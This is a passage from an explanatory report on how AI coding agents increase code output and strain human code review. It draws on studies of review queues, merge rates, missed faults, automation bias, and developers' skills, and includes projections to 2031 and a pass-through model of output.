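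Firms can't easily spread this work across more people. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews. A new employee can start using an agent on the first day but may need months to learn a system well enough to judge changes to it. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule adds work for senior engineers, who are the hardest people to replace.

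Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, which is some reassurance that the extra review kept quality steady. But Woodruff points out that bug reports don't measure outages, and the paper has no data on those.

### Why review became thinner in one study and heavier in the other

The number of changes grew much more at the company that set a target. Firms in the Jellyfish data had about 36% more PRs to review and could handle them by moving people from coding to reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied had 210% more PRs. Even with 50% more reviewers, each reviewer would have had to spend about twice as long reviewing to check them all as before.

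Management decisions also differed. The company with the target rewarded merged PRs and allowed AI systems to approve some changes. Of the Jellyfish firms, 79.1% also had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. He and colleagues counted how many PRs had a human review at all, while Chen and Stratton's main results concern how long reviews took and how many comments they had. Where He and colleagues measured similar things, they found similar results. AI-written PRs took longer to review and drew more comments. The average number of human comments per PR also rose after the company announced its target, even as the share of PRs with a substantive review fell. Reviewers seem to have discussed some changes at more length and given the rest less attention.

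Neither group of companies represents the whole industry. He and colleagues describe their company as unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tools and many new repositories. Woodruff suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper. Review could still have become a formality at some of the 655 firms, since the result is an average across all of them.

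Chen and Stratton's result is probably more typical, at least for the amount of code that agents produced up to mid-2026. What happened at the company with the target may happen at other firms if their output triples too.

### A projection to 2031

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If people keep reviewing at today's speed, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, which would make it about 2.8 times as high in 2031 as it would be at today's review speed.

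These figures show how much could depend on review, but they don't reliably predict what will happen. The estimated effect of agents on finished work went from statistically undetectable in August to 13.7% in November, and a five-year projection magnifies any error in the estimate it starts from. Firms can also respond to a shortage of reviewers by reviewing less, as the company with the target did.

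Woodruff fears that the projection will encourage that. A firm can make review faster with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a diff. It can also raise the limit for automatic approval or set a target for time to merge, which people will meet. Either way, the time to approval falls, and a manager who looks only at that number can't tell whether anyone still understands the changes. Woodruff and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at.

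### Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Large technology companies report the same pressure on reviewers. At Meta, each developer submitted 51% more changes a month over the past year, and changes that people submitted each contained 106% more lines, according to Houck. If all changes grew by that much, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines for others to read. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

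Houck doubts that developers will agree to fill the gap by reviewing more. In Houck's earlier research, developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer's code took a colleague two hours a week to read in 2024, it would now take 16 hours, assuming the colleague still read all of it at the same speed.

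Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even at four times the output, eight times the code would mean twice as many lines to read for the same useful work. This comparison is rough because the survey covered only some employees and asked about a slightly different period.

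Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team down any more, but verification, code review and security did. Anthropic now has an AI reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge.

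Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People are therefore still widely involved, but the figure doesn't show how much time they spend, because a one-line correction and a day of rework would both count. It is also a poor measure of review, because a person may have checked some of the other 12% before they were merged.

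### When the author is an outsider

In a company, an engineer who saves time with an agent can spend some of it reviewing colleagues' code. Public software projects often can't rely on this, because anyone can submit a change and then leave. Even before coding agents, casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.73% of the commits, according to a study that Rahman and colleagues cite. Agents make it easier for casual contributors to submit changes, but the project's maintainers still have to read each change, decide whether it belongs and maintain it afterwards.

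Rahman and colleagues describe several studies of how this affects public projects. Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts about low-quality AI content on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Difficulty with review was one of three main themes, and some posts described contributors saving time by leaving testing and quality control to maintainers. The posts show how the burden shifts but not how often, because people who post about a problem are likely to be those it annoys most.

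Afroz and colleagues studied 294 public projects, interviewed people who work on them and surveyed 229 more. They found that AI-generated contributions were putting growing pressure on projects. The merge rate for changes from one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of those changes may have deserved rejection. But if maintainers protect their time from careless submissions by being stricter with strangers, newcomers who do careful work will also find it harder to get their changes accepted.

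Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, not only maintainers of public projects. Respondents did not say they would reject a change just because an AI had written it. They were willing to review it if it was limited in scope, its author answered questions, and it carried little reviewability debt, such as a missing explanation or no evidence of testing. Otherwise, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change.

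These conditions require the author to do some of the checking before asking for a review. Many public projects have begun to adopt similar conditions. Hora and Robbes found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required a person to be involved, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

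## How does the cost of checking grow as agents produce more?

If people keep checking code as closely as before, the hours they need grow at least in proportion to the amount of code. Review wait times can grow much faster, because a busy reviewer has little spare time for extra work. Much of the extra code also never becomes finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI tools raised developers' commits by about 180% but their releases by only about 30%.

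Checking takes more hours as agents produce more, mainly because agents' changes are larger, people give them longer tasks, one person can run several agents, and few people know the code well enough to judge the results.

### Larger changes

The amount a team has to read is the number of changes multiplied by their average length. According to Faros AI figures cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154% larger, which makes about five times as many lines. In the same figures, review time rose 91%, but this probably includes waiting, so it doesn't show whether anyone read all those lines.

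Some of the extra length adds nothing useful. METR researcher Kwa (2026) reanalyzed data from the ten developers in METR's first trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added 83% more lines per PR when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 22% to 157%). The trial's own adjusted figure was 47% more, and both figures come from early-2025 tools. If the extra lines only do the same job, the reviewer has 83% more to read with no benefit to the project.

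The time needed to review a change carefully may also grow faster than the size of the change. Reviewers in the Cisco study found fewer defects per line in long reviews, so they would have had to slow down or take breaks to stay as thorough.

### Longer tasks

People supervise a smaller share of an agent's actions as its tasks get more complex. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify a large sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

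Experienced users of Claude Code seem to stop approving each action and instead step in when they see something going wrong. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

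Longer tasks do not always need more interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Long unattended runs were still rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. These data stop in early 2026, before today's agents were released.

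When people intervene less often, they have more to check at the end. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking a wrong turn at each step and nobody looks until it finishes. It has an 82% chance of completing a ten-step task without a wrong turn, but only a 36% chance for a fifty-step task. The reviewer of the longer task also has to work out which later steps depended on the wrong turn. Agents correct some of their own errors, and they can stop to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Answering takes the person some time but may prevent hours of wasted work.

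### More agents per person

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and a person then takes ten minutes to check the result and start the next task. One person can keep at most three such agents busy. If the agents' tasks grow to 50 minutes and each check still takes ten, the person can keep six busy. In both cases the person checks six results an hour without a break, so adding agents would not increase output unless each check got shorter.

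Most people run far fewer agents than that. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of Claude Code use, during which 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once and 4.7% ran four or more. Even people who sometimes ran several spent over 80% of their active time with one. The researchers suspect that attention limits how many agents people run, but they could not tell whether people were struggling to follow several agents or had left some to work in the background. The data exclude helper agents that other agents started.

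Extra agents may also produce work that matters less. The METR employee with the largest estimated time savings ran more agents at once than any of the six colleagues studied. But when METR checked eight PRs by one staff member, about three and a half were work that the person would not have done without AI. Someone still has to check that work if it goes into shared code.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated how much work individual engineers now ship in a day. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged PR would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the median. It divided each PR's hours among the days the contributor worked on it, then added up the hours for each day.

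| Quarter | Days of work by one contributor | Worth 12 or more unaided hours | Worth 24 or more unaided hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, on about one day in twelve, the output exceeded what an engineer could have done by hand in 24 hours. As a rough guide to how long reviewing that would take, experts in the GDPval study took 27% as long to assess a piece of office work as other experts had taken to produce it. At that rate, a colleague would need about six and a half hours to check 24 hours' worth of work.

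The three models' estimates are imprecise; for the typical PR, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also warns that the hours are only an upper limit on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. This caveat matters less for the reviewer, who has to check the code whether or not anyone would have written it by hand.

### Too few people who know the code

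Agents make it easier to produce a change without knowing much about the subject. Anthropic found in about 400,000 coding sessions that people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. If the same is true inside a company, many more people can now produce changes, but judging them still takes someone who knows the system. A successful session doesn't mean the code was fit to merge.

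In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of reviewers said they had more PRs to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Careless AI-generated PRs from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9%.

Agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Public projects can respond by refusing some of them. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically closes PRs from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Other projects can limit how many PRs outsiders have open at once, or turn PRs off entirely. These rules protect maintainers' time but hide the problem from researchers, because a project that turns PRs off drops out of any study that counts them.

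### Why waiting grows faster than the work

A simple queue shows how a moderate increase in changes can cause a large delay. Suppose one reviewer handles changes in the order they arrive, that they arrive at random times, and that some take much longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = s × u ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the average time a review takes and u is the share of the available time that the reviewer is busy. As u approaches 1, the reviewer has almost no free time in which to clear a backlog, so the wait grows without limit.

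The table applies the formula to a 35.7% increase in changes, which is how much PRs grew at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Each review takes 30 minutes on average, and nobody adds capacity.

| Reviewer busy before | Reviewer busy after | Wait before | Wait after | Growth in waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 81% | 45 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.9 times |
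| 70% | 95% | 70 minutes | 9.5 hours | 8.1 times |
| 80% | More than 100% | 2 hours | Grows without limit | — |

In the 60% case, the person does 35.7% more reviewing, so the verification tax rises by the same percentage, but the wait grows about 2.9-fold. If each review also takes 6% longer, the wait grows about 4.5-fold.

Waits at those firms grew by much less than this, 59.9%, but the firms also added review capacity, with time spent on review rising by 43.4%. In the example, if a reviewer who starts at 60% busy could handle 12% more changes an hour, the wait would grow by only about 60%. A little extra capacity can therefore prevent much of the delay. On real teams, unlike in the model, colleagues can share a queue and put urgent changes first, which shortens some waits, but agents may finish many tasks at once, which lengthens them.

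Records from the company that aimed to double its output fit this explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* attributes the slower progress of AI-written PRs to a review backlog, which built up because reviewers' capacity had not grown with the number of changes.

Changes can also be merged without review. Faros AI compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use at each organisation in a group with 22,000 developers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that median time in review rose by 441.5% between these periods, while the number of PRs merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Skipping review shortens the queue, so the delay would have been even longer if people had checked every change.

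### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed output through six stages, from lines of code to releases. They combined data on developers' activity in public GitHub projects from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

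Developers often adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which can make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similar developer who had opened a PR on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's year might have been using it privately. They then compared how each person's weekly output changed from their own earlier average. The estimates below are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

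| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Unattended agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| PRs opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

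The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers, and the autocomplete estimates date from 2022. It also leaves out any effect of unattended agents on releases, because these agents can't publish releases themselves. Without them, the estimates are 145% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

Busy periods probably don't explain the results. To test this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Commits rose 23% after developers started using Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, an effect of that size would account for only a small part of the 109% rise with agents working alongside developers.

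The percentages are a poor guide to how much more there is to review because they weight every developer equally. When agents worked alongside developers, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, from about 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, from about 21 a week. Weighting each group by its number of commits gives an overall increase of roughly 70% rather than 109%.

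Human review also can't explain the whole drop from code to releases. The PR count includes every PR a developer opened, so the drop from commits to PRs happened before any colleague reviewed the PRs. A developer who finishes twice as many changes in the same project still counts as working on one project, and a release can contain more improvements than it used to. Some of the gap between commits and releases therefore comes from what the researchers counted.

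More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

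### A model in which review limits output

To explain why gains shrink from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work. When an agent does that work, a person has to review the result before it counts:

usable agent output = the smaller of a and φ × h

Here a is the amount the agent produces, h is the number of hours people spend reviewing it, and φ (phi) is the amount they can review in an hour. Each unit of agent output therefore needs 1/φ hours of review. If φ is four changes an hour, 40 changes need ten hours. If people have only five hours, they can review 20 changes, and the rest add nothing. Under this assumption, the verification tax grows in proportion to the agent's output unless φ changes.

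The pass-through formula shows how much a gain at one stage raises output at the next, if people put no more work into that next stage:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which output grows at the earlier stage, and G is the factor by which it grows at the next. The weight θ (theta) measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one, so a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by about θ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. When σ is low, a surplus of either is of little use without more of the other, like cars without drivers.

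Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose that θ is 0.5 and that the amount of code triples. Then

G = [0.5 × 3^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.24

Tripling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by only 24%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and G is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. The table also covers a θ of 0.75, the value that best fits the researchers' data.

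| Growth in code | Next stage if θ = 0.5 | Next stage if θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.43 times |
| 3 times | 1.24 times | 1.53 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |

A small increase in code carries through to the next stage fairly well, but each further increase adds less. The gain shrinks again at every later stage. When θ is 0.5, tripling the code raises output by 24% at the next stage and by about 10% at the stage after that.

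The researchers estimated θ and σ from autocomplete alone, because it affects only the writing of code. The fitted formula predicts that a 228% rise in lines leads to increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in PRs (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The predictions are close, but the researchers chose the two values to fit these same five results and assumed that both were the same at every stage. They call the exercise suggestive, so 0.25 is best read as a sign that code and human work are hard to substitute for each other.

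### What the model leaves out

The formula holds human work at later stages fixed, but people who spend less time coding can spend more time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and say they made the assumption to keep the formula simple. It makes a large difference. Suppose coding used to take half of people's time, agents now do all of it instantly, and people move all the freed time to the next stage. Human work there doubles, so with θ at 0.5 the ceiling doubles too, from 1.26 to 2.52. The gain would be smaller if some of those people didn't know the code well enough to review it.

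Kwa reaches a more optimistic conclusion with a similar formula in which people can move their time between tasks. Kwa uses it to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done, given an eightfold increase in merged code per person. If σ were as low as 0.3, that increase would mean that coding had become about 114 times as fast and that researchers spent just 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible, argues that σ must be at least 0.5, and estimates that AI has raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold.

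That estimate depends on what the extra code is worth, and it falls to about twofold if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. Kwa says the argument is a personal view and that others at METR disagree with it. It doesn't directly contradict the 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues, because Kwa's σ compares coding with everything else a researcher does, including designing experiments and writing.

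The GitHub data also cover only public projects, so they omit company software, where managers can assign people to review. In November 2025, the study's method could identify 24.2% of the people using GitHub's unattended agent, although public projects accounted for 72.9% of those people's use of it. The study also barely measures quality, so a developer who released the same number of versions with fewer faults would show no gain.

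Finally, the model assigns no value to unreviewed agent output. Real teams can merge it anyway, as the company with the output target often did, so their output can exceed the model's limit. These figures don't include the problems that any merged defects cause later.

### What would loosen the limit

Agents can produce more without adding hours of checking if φ grows as fast as their output. Suppose they produce three times as much. If φ stays the same, checking takes three times as many hours. If φ doubles, it takes 1.5 times as many, and if φ triples, it takes the same number of hours as before.

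People can raise φ by asking for smaller changes and clearer explanations. Automated review may also help, although *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* found no sign that developers who used AI for review had less difficulty with the volume of PRs. A team can also seem to raise φ by reading less closely, but this saves review time by letting more defects through. Chen and Stratton's projection to 2031 shows how much could depend on a real improvement.

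AI can also do work at later stages, where a gain has fewer stages left to pass through before release. With the fitted values of θ and σ, doubling the amount of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling the number of PRs raises them by about 25%.

Agents working alongside developers raised the numbers of files, commits and PRs by much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code. Unattended agents raised PRs by 72% but commits by only 34%, probably because they open PRs themselves. A person still decides whether to merge each PR, so the next gains depend more on whether AI can help with review, testing and release.

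In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that organisations make teams smaller and put more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also suggests using AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. That would shorten the wait for a decision, but not the time people spend reading the code.

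## What gets missed when people read less of the code?

When people read less of the code, more faults probably get through, but a company's usual records may not show the increase. In experiments, reviewers miss about half of the faults in code they do read, so skipping a review removes only a partial check. When a company's output is growing fast, most of the extra faults probably come from the extra code, and a smaller share from people reading less of it.

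### Agents' changes with no recorded human review

About 84% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects show no sign of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. They also compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects that had both.

| | Agents' PRs, all projects | Agents' PRs, projects with both | People's PRs, projects with both |
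|---|---|---|---|
| Number of PRs | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In projects with PRs from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing agents' PRs about as often as one another's. The overall rate of human review is low because of the other projects, where about 90% of agents' PRs had no recorded human review. Many of those projects may belong to people who have no colleague to ask for a review.

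The 84% may include PRs that someone did read. Duma and colleagues counted a PR without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read and silently approved it. The person who instructed the agent may also have read the diff before opening the PR. The count also includes PRs that projects never merged.

But some of the recorded human reviews involved little judgement of the code. In projects with PRs from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's PRs. The researchers counted nearly all of people's other comments as human review, including a bare "thanks".

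### Fewer comments per line

Even where people review changes, they now write far fewer comments per line of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied merged PRs in 2,135 public repositories, mostly from AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level on PRs with no detected AI use, and to 36% on PRs with detected use.

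Among PRs with no detected AI use, the share that had a human review stayed near 80% throughout the study, so a manager who tracked only that share would have noticed nothing. But the share fell from about half to 20% for accounts that merged at least 300 PRs in a quarter, though it was still 44% for those accounts in projects that were active throughout the study.

The table divides the researchers' monthly totals by the number of reviewed PRs, leaving out the high-volume accounts.

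| | March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines per reviewed PR | 371 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Human comments per reviewed PR | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per PR, while the average PR grew by at least 63%. Comments per line fell mostly because PRs got longer. The line counts include automatically generated files, so some of the lines needed little reading.

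A falling comment rate means that written discussion hasn't kept pace with the amount of code, but it doesn't measure how much of the code people read. The rate could also fall because better code gives reviewers less to object to, or because an AI reviewer raises the small points before a person arrives. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, and propose testing people's understanding directly.

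More review comments don't reliably mean fewer bugs either. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 multi-file PRs. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because difficult files attract both comments and bugs. Each extra file in a PR lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files lowered them by about 60%.

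The same study gives some reason to be cautious about splitting work into very small changes. PRs with around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and both smaller and larger ones had higher rates. The measure is loose, though, because more than half of all files counted as having had a bug.

### How many faults reviewers find

Experiments with planted faults measure detection more directly. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people, most of them working developers, each reviewed a code change that contained an ordinary bug and a security fault. Of these, 76 (52%) found the bug and 66 (45%) found the security fault.

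Reviewers noticed a familiar fault far more often than a less familiar one with the same root cause, a failure to check what users enter. The familiar fault left code vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field, and 52 of 80 reviewers noticed it. Only 14 of the 66 reviewers given the less familiar fault noticed it.

The researchers then told the 80 people who had missed the security fault that the change contained one, and asked them to look again. Only 20 found it. Several said they had been looking for other kinds of problem the first time. During the second look, nobody found the ordinary bug they had missed earlier.

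Reviewers seem to find mainly what they are looking for. In an experiment with 150 participants, Braz and Aeberhard (2022, *Less is More*) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain. Asking for this focus takes a team almost no effort, but reviewers who concentrate on security may pay less attention to other faults.

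Attention also falls as a review goes on. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with two defects in different files. The odds of finding one of the defects were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half of reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, only about 26% would find it when the file came last. The order made no difference for the other defect.

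Complex code makes people more likely to accept an incorrect revision. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested code revision, and complexity had this effect whether the revision was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

These exercises differ from ordinary work. The participants didn't know the project and had nothing to lose if they missed a fault, so they probably caught fewer faults. But they also knew that researchers were studying them, and they didn't have dozens of other changes waiting for review.

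None of these experiments shows whether people miss more faults in agents' code than in colleagues' code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* comes close, but all its code was human-written, and the researchers didn't score whether participants found the planted faults. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an earlier laboratory study by Tang and others, in which 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of their performance.

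### Trust in the author

Reviewers judge code partly by who they think wrote it. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was labeled junior or senior and whether the author was said to have used AI.

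The AI label had no detectable effect, but the senior title led engineers to rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure. It didn't change how many comments they wrote, and the researchers didn't measure how many faults they found.

Nearly 98% of the participants used AI to write code, which may explain why the AI label made no difference. In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Suspicion of AI-written code may fade as more people use the tools. Most of the newer study's researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

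The labels described a person who had used AI, so the result may not apply to an agent working alone. But it suggests a risk when a senior engineer submits an agent's change under their own name. Reviewers may judge the code more favorably because the engineer is experienced, even if the engineer barely read it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it. A code reviewer could accept an agent's mistaken explanation of a bug, or skip a file because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong with it.

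Automated reviews can also change where people look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews from a language model. The reviews drew their attention to particular places and helped them find more low-severity problems, but didn't help them find more high-severity ones, save them time or make them more confident.

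Automation bias can affect the person using the agent before a colleague reviews the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes a 47-person experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Someone who believes their code is secure has little reason to warn the reviewer.

The tendency isn't entirely specific to machine output. In the experiment with 385 participants, people accepted wrong suggestions in complex code, with no clear difference between those labeled as human and those labeled as AI. Agents may still make the problem worse because they produce so many finished answers, each with a fluent explanation. Accountability may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

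### Whether future reviewers will have the skills

People who rely on AI while learning may be less able to check its work later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 developers who regularly used Python. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

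The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. AI users were not significantly faster on average. However, they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This breakdown was exploratory, so it is less certain than the overall result. If it is right, people who lean on AI may learn to follow what code does without learning to tell why it fails, and reviewers need both skills.

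How people used the assistant also seemed to matter.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

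These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Still, the pattern suggests that people can use AI without losing much understanding, and that doing so may take only a few extra minutes.

Participants in the experiment used a chat assistant and took a quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less thought from the user. The study doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts. The most direct risk is to people new to a system, whom a company will later need as reviewers.

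### What happens after the merge

In older research cited by Bavota and Russo (2015), parts of a program with a higher share of reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. This suggests that review prevents faults but doesn't prove it, because teams that review more may also be more careful in other ways.

Newer studies of companies have found little change in common measures of quality. The share of PRs that were reverted stayed about the same at the company that doubled its output per developer, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Neither study comes from a company selling coding agents, although Chen and Stratton used data from the analytics vendor Jellyfish. But reverts don't capture faults that went unnoticed or were fixed without a revert, and bug reports don't capture outages or problems that nobody reported.

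*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an academic study, compared more than 500,000 code samples written by people and three AI models. The AI-generated code was generally simpler but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. This is limited evidence of harm because the models are now old and the samples had not been through a project's review and tests. The study therefore shows what reviewers might have to catch rather than what they miss.

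*AI Is still making code worse* (Bowley, 2025) reports on a Carnegie Mellon University study of hundreds of projects. Code complexity grew faster in projects that used AI than in comparison projects, even after the researchers accounted for how much code people had added. Complexity makes faults harder to find, and reviewers accept more wrong answers in complex code.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that respondents linked AI-generated code to more debugging and more failures. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures and so benefits if companies worry about them. The survey also relies on people's impressions, and respondents may have blamed AI for failures that would have happened anyway.

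These findings are compatible, because faults can increase while the revert rate stays steady. At the company that doubled its output per developer, the share of PRs with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%, and the number of PRs grew 3.1-fold. The table assumes that one PR in ten contains a fault, a substantive review catches half of these faults, and a silent approval catches none.

| | Before | After |
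|---|---|---|
| PRs | 100 | 310 |
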